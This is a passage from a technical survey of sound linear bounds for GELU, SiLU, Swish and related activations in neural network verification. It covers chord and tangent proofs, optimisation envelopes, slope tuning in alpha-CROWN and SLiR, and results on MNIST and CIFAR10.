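When $l < -\sqrt2 < u \le 0$, the curve is concave up to $-\sqrt2$ and convex after it. A tangent to the concave part is a valid upper line if it lies on or above the curve at $u$. It is then on or above the curve at both ends of the convex part, and a convex curve never rises above the straight line between its ends. By the same reasoning, a tangent to the convex part is a valid lower line if it lies on or below the curve at $l$. If no tangent meets the condition, the chord between the curve's points at $l$ and $u$ replaces it.

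The table shows how the lines change for $l = -3$ as the right endpoint moves towards zero. The limits are rounded to the safe side.

| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| $[-3, -1]$ | tangent at any point from −3 to −1.67 | chord |
| $[-3, -0.5]$ | tangent at any point from −3 to −2.12 | tangent at any point from −0.97 to −0.5 |
| $[-3, -0.05]$ | chord | tangent at any point from −0.97 to −0.05 |

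On $[-3, -1]$ the chord lies below the curve. On $[-3, -0.5]$ it crosses the curve, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and both bounding lines have to be tangents. On $[-3, -0.05]$ the chord lies above the curve.

A program does not need separate code for positive intervals. Because $f(x) = f(-x) + x$, if the line $ax + b$ bounds GELU from above or below on $[-u, -l]$, then the line $(1-a)x + b$ bounds it from the same side on $[l, u]$.

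### Why the chord is valid across zero

For every interval with $l < 0 < u$, whether it contains no inflection point, one or both, Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper line and a tangent as the lower line. They state this rule without proof, but a proof follows from the curvature of the three pieces.

The first step is to show that the slope of the chord,

$$m = \frac{f(u) - f(l)}{u - l},$$

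lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is positive because $f(u) > 0 > f(l)$. It is below 1 if $f(u) - u < f(l) - l$. By the symmetry of GELU, the left side of this inequality equals $f(-u)$, which is negative, and the right side equals $f(-l)$, which is positive.

The rest of the proof compares the curve with the chord on each piece.

- **Left of $-\sqrt2$.** The curve is concave here, so its slope decreases from left to right. It starts near 0 on the far left, so it is negative throughout this piece. The curve and the chord start together at $l$, after which the curve falls and the chord rises. The curve is therefore below the chord up to $-\sqrt2$.
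- **Right of $\sqrt2$.** The slope decreases towards 1, so it is above 1 throughout this piece, while the chord's slope is below 1. The curve and the chord meet at $u$. Going left from there, the curve drops faster than the chord, so it is below the chord back to $\sqrt2$.
- **Between the inflection points.** The curve is convex here. At both ends of this piece it lies on or below the chord, either by the steps above or because the end is $l$ or $u$ itself. A convex curve stays below the straight line between its ends, so it stays below the chord too.

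If the interval does not reach one of the tails, the step for that tail drops out.

The chord is also the best upper line on such an interval, because every valid upper line must be at least as high as the curve at $l$ and $u$, and therefore at least as high as the chord everywhere between them. Only the lower line is therefore left to tune.

### The extreme tangent points

Take a tangent at a point $t$ between the inflection points. On the convex middle piece it lies below the curve. On the left piece the curve is concave, so it lies above the straight line that joins its own points at $l$ and $-\sqrt2$. If the tangent is no higher than the curve at both of these inputs, it is below the curve on the whole piece. It already satisfies this at $-\sqrt2$, so only the height at $l$ remains to be checked. On the right piece, in the same way, only the height at $u$ matters. The tangent at $t$ is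 thus a valid lower line exactly when

$$f(t) + f'(t)(l - t) \le f(l) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(t) + f'(t)(u - t) \le f(u).$$

Differentiating the left-hand sides with respect to $t$ gives $f''(t)(l-t)$ and $f''(t)(u-t)$. On the middle piece $f''$ is positive, so as $t$ moves to the right, the tangent's height at $l$ falls and its height at $u$ rises. The first condition therefore holds from some point $\underline\alpha$ onwards and the second holds up to some point $\overline\alpha$. These two extreme tangent points satisfy the conditions with equality, which gives the equations of Shi and colleagues:

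$$f'(\underline\alpha)(\underline\alpha - l) + f(l) = f(\underline\alpha), \qquad f'(\overline\alpha)(\overline\alpha - u) + f(u) = f(\overline\alpha).$$

The tangent at $\underline\alpha$ passes through the left endpoint of the curve, and the tangent at $\overline\alpha$ passes through the right endpoint. Every tangent point from $\underline\alpha$ to $\overline\alpha$ gives a valid lower line.

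Neither equation has a closed-form solution, so Shi and colleagues solve them by binary search. For the left one, when $l < -\sqrt2$, the search can start with the bracket $[-\sqrt2, x^*]$. The tangent at $-\sqrt2$ is too high at $l$, because it lies above the concave piece. The tangent at $x^*$ is the horizontal line through the global minimum, so it is never above the curve. Each step takes the tangent at the midpoint of the bracket and checks its height at $l$. If the tangent is not above the curve there, the midpoint replaces the right end of the bracket, and otherwise it replaces the left end. The right end is always a valid tangent point, up to floating-point rounding, so it is the end to use when the search stops.

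The search needs the bracket because $\underline\alpha = l$ always satisfies the first equation. If $l$ is in the concave tail, this solution gives a tangent that lies above the curve, and a search that converged to it would produce an unsound bound. If $l \ge -\sqrt2$, the tangent at $l$ is valid, so the program can use $\underline\alpha = l$ without searching.

The value of $\overline\alpha$ follows from the mirror symmetry. If $u > \sqrt2$, then $\overline\alpha$ is the negative of the left extreme point for an interval starting at $-u$, and it lies between $0.752$ and $\sqrt2$. If $u \le \sqrt2$, then $\overline\alpha = u$. The tangents at all the interval's points between $-0.752$ and $0.752$ are valid however wide the interval is.

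### A full example on [−2, 1]

The interval $[-2, 1]$ contains the minimum and the left inflection point, but not the right one. The endpoint values are $f(-2) = -0.0455$ and $f(1) = 0.8413$. The chord has slope

$$m = \frac{0.8413 + 0.0455}{3} \approx 0.296,$$

and, with the constant rounded up, the upper line is $0.2956\,x + 0.5458$.

The right endpoint lies in the convex part, so $\overline\alpha = 1$. The left endpoint lies in the concave tail, so $\underline\alpha$ needs a search. Substituting $f(t) = t\,\Phi(t)$ and $f'(t) = \Phi(t) + t\varphi(t)$ into the height of the tangent at $l$ gives

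$$f(t) + f'(t)(l - t) = l\,\Phi(t) + t\,(l-t)\,\varphi(t).$$

With $l = -2$, this must not exceed $-0.0455$. The search starts from the bracket $[-1.414, -0.752]$:

1. The midpoint is $-1.083$. Its tangent is at $-0.058$ when $x = -2$, which is low enough, so $\underline\alpha$ lies further left.
2. The next midpoint is $-1.249$. Its tangent is at $-0.040$, which is too high, so $\underline\alpha$ lies further right.
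3. At $-1.166$ the height is $-0.047$, which is low enough.
4. At $-1.207$ the height is $-0.043$, which is too high.

After three more steps the bracket is about $[-1.181, -1.176]$, and further steps converge to $\underline\alpha \approx -1.181$. The tangent at the rounded value $-1.18$ is still valid, but the tangent at $-1.3$ is 0.008 above the curve at $x = -2$.

The valid lower lines are therefore the tangents at all points from $-1.18$ to $1$. The table lists five of them, and its last column gives the area between the tangent and the chord over the interval, a common measure of how loose a relaxation is.

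| Tangent point | Slope | Height at −2 | Height at 1 | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.18 | −0.116 | −0.046 | −0.393 | 1.85 |
| −0.752 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.170 | 1.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.133 | −0.353 | 0.044 | 1.66 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.000 | 0.500 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.083 | −2.409 | 0.841 | 3.54 |

No line in the table is best everywhere. The tangent at $-1.18$ is nearly exact at the left end and poor at the right end, and the tangent at $1$ is the reverse. The horizontal line gives the exact minimum of the output range. The line that gives the best bound on the network's output depends on the other layers, and a verifier can search for it by gradient descent.

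The tangent at $-0.5$, the middle of the interval, gives the smallest area. This is no accident. The area between two lines that do not cross is the width of the interval times the distance between the lines at its midpoint. The chord is fixed, so the best lower line is the one that is highest at the midpoint, and no valid line can be higher there than the curve itself. The tangent at the midpoint reaches the curve. With the constant rounded down, the resulting relaxation is

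$$0.1325\,x - 0.0881 \;\le\; \text{GELU}(x) \;\le\; 0.2956\,x + 0.5458 \qquad \text{on } [-2, 1].$$

If the midpoint lies outside the range of valid tangent points, the tangent at the nearest end of that range gives the smallest area. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* starts from this choice. It also divides GELU into more cases than Shi and colleagues do, according to whether the chord or a tangent is valid on each side. Its bounds were significantly tighter before tuning, but the difference was minimal afterward. The finer case analysis therefore matters most for verifiers that don't tune their lines.

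### SiLU and Swish

The proof for the chord uses four properties of GELU. GELU is negative to the left of zero and positive to the right. From left to right, it is concave, then convex, then concave again. Its slope is negative in the left tail and above 1 in the right tail. It also satisfies $f(x) - f(-x) = x$. SiLU has all four properties, so the same rule works with the inflection points at $\pm 2.399$ and the minimum at $-1.278$.

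The search needs only a different height formula. For any function of the form $f(x) = x\,g(x)$ with a smooth gate $g$, the tangent at $t$ has the height

$$l\,g(t) + t\,(l-t)\,g'(t)$$

at $x = l$. For SiLU the gate is $\sigma$, and $g'(t) = \sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$.

SiLU's convex part is wider than GELU's, so more intervals need no search. On $[-2, 1]$ SiLU is convex. The chord has slope $0.323$, and the tangent at any point of the interval is a valid lower line. A search is needed only when an endpoint is more than 2.399 from zero. For $l = -4$ the search gives $\underline\alpha \approx -1.879$.

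Swish with a positive $\beta$ doesn't need its own search, because $\text{Swish}_\beta(x) = \text{SiLU}(\beta x)/\beta$. A program can compute the lines for SiLU on $[\beta l, \beta u]$ and convert them. If $ax + b$ bounds SiLU there, then $ax + b/\beta$ bounds $\text{Swish}_\beta$ on $[l, u]$. The slope stays the same, and the tangent points are divided by $\beta$. For $\beta = 2$, the interval $[-2, 1]$ becomes $[-4, 2]$ for SiLU, so the valid tangent points for Swish run from about $-0.939$ to $1$. SiLU itself needed no search on $[-2, 1]$. A larger $\beta$ moves the inflection points towards zero, so the tails occupy more of the interval.

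If training makes $\beta$ negative, the identity $x\,\sigma(\beta x) = -\text{Swish}_{|\beta|}(-x)$ reduces the problem to the case of positive $\beta$. The leading minus sign swaps the upper and lower lines. For $\beta = 0$, Swish is the line $x/2$, so the relaxation is exact.

### Envelopes in global optimisation

Wilhelm and colleagues reached the same geometry through work on global optimisation, such as finding the best operating point of a chemical process that a network models. Solvers for such problems can use curved bounds if the lower bound is convex and the upper bound is concave. The tightest such bounds are the convex envelope, the highest convex function below the curve, and the concave envelope, the lowest concave function above it.

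Envelopes for older activations already existed. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (2018) derived them for tanh and obtained those of the sigmoid by rewriting it as a shifted and rescaled tanh. Wilhelm and colleagues added GELU and SiLU, and they sort intervals by the inflection points instead of by zero. With no inflection point inside, one envelope is the curve itself and the other is the chord. With one inside, they use the construction for S-shaped functions, turned upside down if the curve is concave first. With both inside, the concave envelope is the chord, and the convex envelope has three parts:

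$$f^{\text{cv}}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the line from } (l, f(l)) \text{ to } (p, f(p)) & \text{for } l \le x < p,\\ f(x) & \text{for } p \le x < q,\\ \text{the line from } (q, f(q)) \text{ to } (u, f(u)) & \text{for } q \le x \le u.\end{cases}$$

The points $p$ and $q$, which Wilhelm and colleagues call tie points, satisfy the same equations as $\underline\alpha$ and $\overline\alpha$. The two straight parts of the convex envelope therefore lie on the tangents at $\underline\alpha$ and $\overline\alpha$, and the tangents at points in between touch its curved part. It follows that the rule of Shi and colleagues excludes no useful lower line, because a line lies below the curve exactly when it lies below the envelope, and every such line is no higher than one of these tangents over the whole interval.

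The two ways of sorting intervals give the same lines. Wilhelm and colleagues would treat $[-2, 1]$ as a case with one inflection point and look for an upper line through the right endpoint that touches the concave tail. No such line exists, so they would use the chord instead, as in the rule for intervals that cross zero.

The theorem about the chord is correct, but the paper's proof is incomplete. It uses only the fact that the function falls to its minimum and then rises. GELU also does this on $[-3, -0.5]$, but the chord is not an upper bound there. At $x = -2.5$, the chord is at $-0.034$ and the curve is at $-0.016$. The theorem does not cover this interval because it contains only one inflection point, but the example shows that falling and then rising is not enough. The proof also needs the slopes in the two tails.

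To measure the gain, Wilhelm and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each activation, with two to five inputs and one to four hidden layers of two to five neurons. They gave their solver, EAGO, 15 minutes to minimise the sum of the outputs, once with the envelopes and once with bounds built from the separate operations in the activation's formula. The mean times in the table are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very slow problems. The remaining gap is the distance between the solver's upper and lower bounds on the optimum, relative to the larger of the two, averaged over the problems it did not finish.

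| Activation and bounds | Problems solved | Mean time (s) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, envelopes | 76 | 19.6 | 0.95 |
| GELU, separate operations | 59 | 82.7 | 33 |
| SiLU, envelopes | 91 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| SiLU, separate operations | 78 | 36.8 | 9.9 |

The envelopes made the solver about four times faster on GELU and seven times faster on SiLU. The commercial solver BARON solved 87 of the SiLU problems, and the open-source solver SCIP solved 64. Neither supports GELU. The experiment is good evidence that tight bounds reduce the solver's work, but it only weakly supports conclusions about networks of practical size, because the networks tested were untrained and had at most 20 hidden neurons.

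An envelope for the activation alone is still somewhat loose, because it ignores which inputs produced the pre-activation. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{GELU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$. Its pre-activation lies in $[-2, 2]$, and at zero the chord allows outputs up to $0.955$. At the corner $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, the pre-activation is zero and the true output is 0. The concave envelope of the whole neuron, as a function of both inputs, equals the true output at every corner of the box, so it is also 0 at this corner.

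*Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) computes such envelopes of whole neurons for convex and S-shaped activations, but GELU and SiLU are in neither class. *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks* tested these envelopes with tanh and SELU, a scaled exponential linear unit. The envelopes could tighten the relaxations and reduce the number of iterations and the computing time. However, when the solver also used its relaxations to shrink the intervals of the variables, separate envelopes were often faster, because they let it tighten the pre-activation intervals as well.

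### The exact range of the slope

On a closed interval, the slope of GELU takes its largest and smallest values at the endpoints or at any inflection points ($\pm\sqrt2$) inside the interval, just as its value does at the endpoints or the minimum. On $[-2, 1]$ the slope is $-0.085$ at the left end, $1.083$ at the right end and $-0.129$ at $-\sqrt2$, so its exact range is $[-0.129, 1.083]$. The same method works for SiLU, whose inflection points are at $\pm 2.399$.

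*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* uses this range for networks that compute on encrypted data. The encryption scheme supports additions and multiplications but not GELU, so the designers replace each activation with a polynomial. They must then prove a bound on how far the new network's outputs can be from the original's.

Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation is $x$ in the polynomial network and $x - \Delta$ in the original one, where $\Delta$ is the error that has built up in earlier layers. If the slope of $f$ lies in $[s_1, s_2]$ on an interval that contains both values, the mean value theorem gives

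$$s_1\Delta \;\le\; f(x) - f(x - \Delta) \;\le\; s_2\Delta \qquad \text{for } \Delta \ge 0,$$

with the two sides exchanged for negative $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ can have either sign and lies in $[-d, d]$, two parallel lines enclose all cases:

$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}\,\Delta - \frac{s_2-s_1}{2}\,d \;\le\; f(x) - f(x-\Delta) \;\le\; \frac{s_1+s_2}{2}\,\Delta + \frac{s_2-s_1}{2}\,d.$$

The method then adds the largest difference between the polynomial and GELU to the upper line and subtracts it from the lower one. On $[-2, 1]$ with $d = 0.01$, the lines before this step are $0.477\,\Delta \pm 0.0061$. If the slope range were too narrow, the lines would be too close together, and the proved error could be smaller than the real one.

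For an image classifier with four layers of 256 neurons and polynomials of degree 119, the method proved a maximum output error of 0.0003 with GELU, compared with 2.93 for a similar network with the ReLU. Most of this difference comes from GELU's smoothness, which makes it much easier to approximate with a polynomial. Computing the error bounds also took less time for GELU networks than for ReLU networks, because using the slope range means the GELU bound needs only a few slope values, while the ReLU bound requires the roots of polynomials.

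## Tuning the slopes of the bounding lines

Of the valid lower lines for GELU on $[-2, 1]$, the tangent at $-0.5$ encloses the smallest area with the chord. Many verifiers use the smallest-area lines at every neuron. Paulsen and Wang (2022) explain in *LinSyn* that a verifier would ideally choose the lines that make the network's output intervals as narrow as possible, but this is impractical to compute because it involves every neuron at once. The area at a single neuron is easy to compute and usually works well as a substitute. Minimizing it can still produce a line that fails to prove a true property.

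### Why the smallest area can be the wrong target

A verifier may need a lower bound on $\text{GELU}(z)$ for a neuron whose pre-activation $z$ lies in $[-2, 1]$. In another network, it may need a lower bound on $\text{GELU}(z) - 0.5z$, for example because a skip connection carries $z$ past the activation. The table shows the bounds that three of the valid lower lines give.

| Tangent point | Area between the lines | Bound on GELU(z) | Bound on GELU(z) − 0.5z |
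|---|---|---|---|
| −0.752 | 1.70 | −0.170 | −0.670 |
| −0.5 | 1.66 | −0.353 | −0.456 |
| 0 | 1.94 | −1.000 | 0 |

The true minima of $\text{GELU}(z)$ and $\text{GELU}(z) - 0.5z$ are $-0.170$ and $0$. The horizontal line gives the exact bound on the first, and the tangent at zero gives the exact bound on the second. The smallest-area line gives looser bounds on both. For example, the horizontal line proves that $\text{GELU}(z) + 0.3 > 0$ because it gives a lower bound of $0.130$ on the left side, while the smallest-area line gives a lower bound of $-0.053$, which leaves the property undecided.

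The area weights every $z$ in the interval equally, but the bound depends only on the worst $z$, which is determined by the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues make the same point about multiplication, where the lines with the smallest gap at one node are optimal for that node but not necessarily for the final bounds.

### Gradient descent on the lines

α-CROWN chooses the lines by their effect on the output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed the method for ReLU networks, where each neuron whose interval contains zero has its own lower slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Bound propagation then gives a line in the network's input whose coefficients depend on all these slopes, and the best lower bound is

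$$\max_{\alpha}\; \min_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl(A_0(\alpha)\,x + c(\alpha)\bigr).$$

The inner minimum over the box has a closed formula, so the output bound is a differentiable function of the slopes, and standard machine-learning software can compute its gradient. In each round the verifier propagates the bounds, changes every slope a little in the direction that raises the output bound, and moves any slope outside $[0, 1]$ to the nearest endpoint. The search may miss the best slopes, but every set of slopes it tries gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

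For GELU on an interval that crosses zero, the tunable parameter is the point where the lower line is tangent to the curve. Shi and colleagues keep this point between its two extremes.

The toy neuron shows the process. To bound $\text{GELU}(z)$ on $[-2, 1]$ from below, start with the tangent at $t = -0.5$. This line rises, so its lowest point is at $z = -2$, where its height is $-0.353$. That height changes with $t$ at the rate

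$$f''(t)(-2 - t) = -0.924,$$

so moving the tangent point to the left raises the bound. With a step size of 0.1, the next three tangent points are $-0.592$, $-0.670$ and $-0.736$, and the bounds are $-0.274$, $-0.219$ and $-0.179$. A fourth step would pass the minimum at $-0.752$. Beyond it the line slopes downwards, its lowest point is at $z = 1$, and the gradient sends the tangent point back to the right.

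In a deep network, tuning also narrows the pre-activation intervals. Earlier verifiers often used a linear programming solver on the relaxed network, which finds the exact optimum under linear constraints. With the same pre-activation intervals, the best slopes for a ReLU network give the same bound as the solver. But the solver must treat the intervals as constants, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN computes the intervals from the slopes of earlier layers, so changing a slope in layer 1 can narrow an interval in layer 3 and tighten the lines there.

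Xu and colleagues plot one example in which the bound starts well below the solver's and rises above it during tuning. When they gave the solver the tuned intervals, its bound was only slightly better than the tuned one. On a graphics processor, their method was ten to a hundred times faster than the solver.

### Lines from sampling and a proof

α-CROWN needs a family of lines that someone has already proved valid. Before SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, three tools computed lines for an activation from little more than its formula, without an expert's case analysis. Each returns one pair of lines per interval and does no tuning.

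LinSyn first approximates the smallest-area line and then adjusts it to make it sound. For an upper line, it samples the activation at evenly spaced points and uses linear programming to find the smallest-area line on or above all the samples. The curve may still rise above this line between samples, so LinSyn estimates the largest excess with a numerical optimiser and raises the line by that amount plus a small margin. It then uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to prove that the line is valid. dReal divides the interval into smaller pieces until it can decide each one by interval arithmetic. If the proof fails, LinSyn raises the line by another millionth and tries again. Computing a pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

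Paulsen and Wang compare the result with decomposition on a Swish activation over $[-1.5, 5.5]$. auto_LiRPA bounds the sigmoid first and the product second, and obtains

$$-0.15\,x - 0.495 \;\le\; \text{Swish}(x) \;\le\; 0.825\,x + 0.96,$$

with rounded coefficients. The upper line is almost the chord, but the lower line falls while the function rises. At $x = 5.5$ it is at $-1.32$, where Swish is $5.48$. The two lines enclose an area of about 23.8. The chord and the best tangent enclose 5.9.

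This looseness had a large effect on whole networks. On a classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, auto_LiRPA certified 34% of the correctly classified test images with Swish and 1% with GELU. Using LinSyn's lines raised these figures to 76% and 72%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it raised them from 3% to 35% with Swish and from 0% to 31% with GELU. GELU did worse than Swish under decomposition, probably because the GELU formula used here contains a cube and a tanh as well as products.

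Paulsen and Wang also tested LSTMs, networks for text that multiply a sigmoid of one variable by a tanh of another. On these networks, auto_LiRPA certified 93% and LinSyn 91%. Decomposition loses little when the factors have separate inputs, which supports the explanation that its losses on Swish and GELU come from ignoring the shared input.

In *SOL* (2023), Biktairov and Deshmukh replaced the solver with a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the function never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. They first proved that the valid upper line with the smallest area is one that meets the concave envelope at the interval's midpoint. SOL then divides the interval into pieces and finds the best line for their centres. If $\delta$ is half the width of a piece, the curve can rise by at most $L\delta$ between the centre and the edge, and the line can fall by at most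 $L\delta$. A line that is $2L\delta$ above the curve at the centre is therefore valid on the whole piece.

For GELU, $L = 1.129$ is large enough everywhere, so a piece of width 0.1 needs a gap of 0.113. The gap is much smaller than that near a contact point, so SOL halves the pieces there and solves again. It stops once shifting the line up by no more than the chosen tolerance makes it sound. Unlike LinSyn, SOL then guarantees that the area is close to the smallest possible.

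The third tool, from *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022), does most of its computation before verification starts. It divides all intervals within $[-10, 10]$ into groups and gives each group a template, either a chord or a tangent. For tangents, a small neural network or a linear regression predicts the contact point from $l$ and $u$. A global optimiser then finds the largest violation of the bound over the group, and the tool shifts every line in the group by that amount. During verification, it only looks up the template and evaluates it.

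The shared shift can make a bound much looser. Kern and colleagues show a Mish interval whose tangent was nearly tight until its group's shift moved the line far from the curve. For intervals that extend outside $[-10, 10]$, the tool returns to decomposition.

These tools are all hard to combine with gradient descent, because each new slope would need a new proof of soundness. In tests by Kern and colleagues, LinSyn took 1,345 seconds on an MNIST network with GELU. Repeating this for 40 rounds of tuning would take about 15 hours.

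### Fixing the slope first

SLiR, short for Shifting-based Linear Relaxations, takes the slope $m$ as given and computes the height of the line from it:

$$\overline{b}(m) = \max_{x \in [l,u]} \bigl(f(x) - mx\bigr), \qquad \underline{b}(m) = \min_{x \in [l,u]} \bigl(f(x) - mx\bigr).$$

Since $f(x) - mx$ lies between its minimum and its maximum, $mx + \underline{b}(m)$ is a valid lower line and $mx + \overline{b}(m)$ a valid upper line for every $m$. Gradient steps can therefore change the slope without making the bounds unsound. The upper and lower lines of a neuron have separate slopes.

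On an interval, the extremes of $f(x) - mx$ lie at the endpoints, at kinks, or at points where the slope of $f$ equals $m$. HardSwish is $0$ for $x \le -3$, $x(x+3)/6$ between $-3$ and $3$, and $x$ for $x \ge 3$. The slope of the curved piece is $(2x+3)/6$, which equals $m$ at $x = 3m - 1.5$. For the interval $[-4, 2]$ and $m = 0.2$, the points to check are $-4$, $-3$, $-0.9$ and $2$.

| x | Reason for checking it | HardSwish(x) | HardSwish(x) − 0.2x |
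|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | left endpoint | 0 | 0.800 |
| −3 | the parabola begins | 0 | 0.600 |
| −0.9 | the slope is 0.2 | −0.315 | −0.135 |
| 2 | right endpoint | 1.667 | 1.267 |

The smallest and largest values in the last column are the offsets, so

$$0.2\,x - 0.135 \;\le\; \text{HardSwish}(x) \;\le\; 0.2\,x + 1.267 \qquad \text{on } [-4, 2].$$

If the optimiser changes the lower slope to 0.3, the contact point moves to $-0.6$ and the lower offset to $-0.060$. To find these values, the program only has to evaluate the same short list again. For a small change in $m$, the line turns about its contact point, which gives the optimiser its gradient.

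Adding a new activation takes little programming if there is a formula for these points. The activations that both tools support take 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

### Envelopes for GELU, Swish and Mish

No closed formula gives the points where the slope of GELU, Swish or Mish equals $m$. SLiR replaces each of these curves with two chains of straight pieces, one above the curve and one below it. It builds them once, before tuning starts:

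1. Starting from the left, the program lengthens a chord until its distance from the curve reaches about $10^{-4}$, and then begins the next chord there. Flat parts of the curve get long chords and strongly bent parts get short ones.
2. For each chord, the program computes a guaranteed upper limit on how far the curve rises above it, and moves the chord up by that amount. This gives the upper envelope. Moving the chords down in the same way gives the lower envelope.
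3. During tuning, the program maximises the upper envelope minus $mx$ instead of $f(x) - mx$. On a piece with slope $\gamma$ this difference is linear, so its maximum is at the right end if $\gamma > m$ and otherwise at the left end. One evaluation per piece is enough.

Neighbouring pieces may not meet after the shift, but the proof only requires each piece to lie on the correct side of the curve. All neurons in a layer share the same envelopes, which cover the range from the lowest $l$ to the highest $u$ in that layer. The amount of work in step 2 therefore depends on the width of this range, not on the number of neurons, which is 1,568 in the first layer of the MNIST network that Kern and colleagues tested.

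The guarantee in step 2 comes from Piyavskii's method, which also relies on a Lipschitz constant, $L$. The method samples the function at two points and draws a line of steepness $L$ down from each towards the other. Between these points, the function cannot drop below the V that the lines form, so the bottom of the V is a sound lower bound. The method then samples the function where the V is lowest, replaces the V with two smaller ones, and continues with whichever V is lowest. It stops when the lowest V is within the tolerance of the function, or after 1,000 rounds. To find an upper bound, it applies the same procedure to the negative of the function.

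On $[-1, -0.5]$, GELU has endpoint values $-0.159$ and $-0.154$ and never goes below $-0.170$. The global constant $1.129$ gives a V that reaches down to $-0.439$. The slope on this interval is never steeper than $0.133$, and a V with that constant reaches only $-0.190$. Kern and colleagues let the user supply such local constants.

Their other improvement accounts for the sign of the slope $\gamma$ of the line that SLiR subtracts. The standard method uses $L + |\gamma|$ as the constant for $f(x) - \gamma x$. If the slope of $f$ lies between $-L$ and $L$, the slope of the difference lies between $-L - \gamma$ and $L - \gamma$, so one side of the V can be less steep. Both changes reduce the number of rounds needed and tighten the limits that remain when the rounds run out.

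### Keeping the slopes in a useful range

Every slope gives a sound bound, but some slopes are not worth using. In the HardSwish example, the upper line with slope 0.2 is at $0.467$ when $x = -4$, where the function is 0. The chord has slope $0.278$ and touches the curve at both ends of the interval. Within the interval, it is lower than the first line everywhere except at $x = 2$, where they meet, so any property that can be verified with the first line can also be verified with the chord.

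Kern and colleagues prove that an upper line is worth considering only if its slope is within the range of slopes of the activation's concave envelope. For any steeper or flatter line, another valid line with a slope in that range is lower everywhere except at one endpoint, where it is no higher. The convex envelope limits the slopes of lower lines in the same way. For HardSwish on $[-4, 2]$, the concave envelope is the chord, so the only useful slope for an upper line is $0.278$. The useful slopes for a lower line run from $-0.167$ to $1.167$.

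For GELU on an interval that crosses zero, the rule gives the same lines as α-CROWN. On $[-2, 1]$, the slope of the lower line can range from $-0.116$ to $1.083$. SLiR finds these limits without analyzing inflection points. It computes the convex hull of points sampled on the curve and takes the smallest and largest slopes of the hull's upper and lower edges. Sampling makes the limits approximate, but errors in them affect only the tightness of the bounds, not their soundness.

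The width of the useful range varies greatly between neurons and activations. For LogLog, an S-shaped function, one interval allows upper slopes only from $0.057$ to $0.125$. A gradient step that suits a wide range could jump across a narrow one. When Kern and colleagues tuned the slopes of one CIFAR10 network directly, the bounds became much worse after the first step, and even with the limits in place the result depended heavily on the step size. They therefore tune an unrestricted number $\theta$ and compute the slope as

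$$m = a_{\min} + (a_{\max} - a_{\min})\,\sigma(\theta),$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the limits and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The slope can never leave its range, and the same change in $\theta$ moves it less when the range is narrow. On $[-2, 1]$, $\theta = 0$ gives GELU a lower slope of about $0.48$, halfway between the limits. Since tuning can change the pre-activation intervals, the program recomputes the limits in every round.

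SLiR first takes 100 gradient steps to minimise the area at each neuron. Starting from the resulting slopes, it then takes 20 steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR10

Kern and colleagues compared the methods on convolutional networks that Paulsen and Wang had trained. The MNIST networks have hidden layers of 1,568, 784 and 256 neurons, and the CIFAR10 networks have hidden layers of 2,048, 2,048, 1,024 and 256. For each network they took 100 images and skipped the misclassified ones. Each pixel could change by up to $8/255$ on MNIST and $1/255$ on CIFAR10. They also attacked every image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a change that alters the classification. The number of images for which PGD found no such change is an upper limit on how many any sound verifier could prove robust.

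The table gives the number of verified instances. A dash means the tool does not support the activation. The figures for SOL come from its own paper.

| Method | MNIST GELU | MNIST Swish | MNIST Mish | CIFAR10 GELU | CIFAR10 Swish | CIFAR10 Mish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived the attack | 92 | 86 | 92 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| SOL | 73 | 76 | – | 20 | 24 | – |
| LinSyn | 72 | 76 | – | 20 | 23 | – |
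| Example-guided | 70 | 74 | 28 | 19 | 23 | 19 |
| α-CROWN, initial | 64 | 34 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| α-CROWN, tuned | 70 | 47 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| SLiR, initial | 72 | 76 | 63 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| SLiR, tuned | 75 | 76 | 66 | 21 | 23 | 20 |

The largest differences come from decomposition. On MNIST, tuned α-CROWN verified 47 images with Swish and 6 with Mish, while tuned SLiR verified 76 and 66. Tuning the slopes for the decomposed Swish added 13 images, but the total was still far below LinSyn's, which used one fixed pair of lines per neuron.

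The α-CROWN results for GELU show how much a dedicated relaxation can help. In LinSyn's 2022 comparison, auto_LiRPA certified 34% of the MNIST images with Swish and 1% with GELU. Four years later, α-CROWN's initial lines verified the same number of images with Swish as before, but 64 with GELU. The most likely reason is that, in between, Shi and colleagues added a dedicated relaxation for GELU.

With that relaxation, α-CROWN comes much closer to SLiR on GELU, verifying 70 images against SLiR's 75 on MNIST and 14 against 21 on CIFAR10. Both tools choose from the same lines when the interval crosses zero, so the choice of lines available can explain little of this gap. The initial lines probably explain more. Kern and colleagues show several GELU intervals on which α-CROWN's initial lines enclose a larger area than SLiR's, and α-CROWN already verified eight fewer images than SLiR on MNIST before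 tuning.

Results on sigmoid and tanh also suggest that SLiR's main advantage comes from avoiding decomposition. α-CROWN has well-developed rules for both functions. On MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, it verified 33 images with sigmoid and 20 with tanh. SLiR verified 33 and 21 with exact formulas for the contact points, but took longer. With piecewise linear envelopes instead, it verified 31 and 21.

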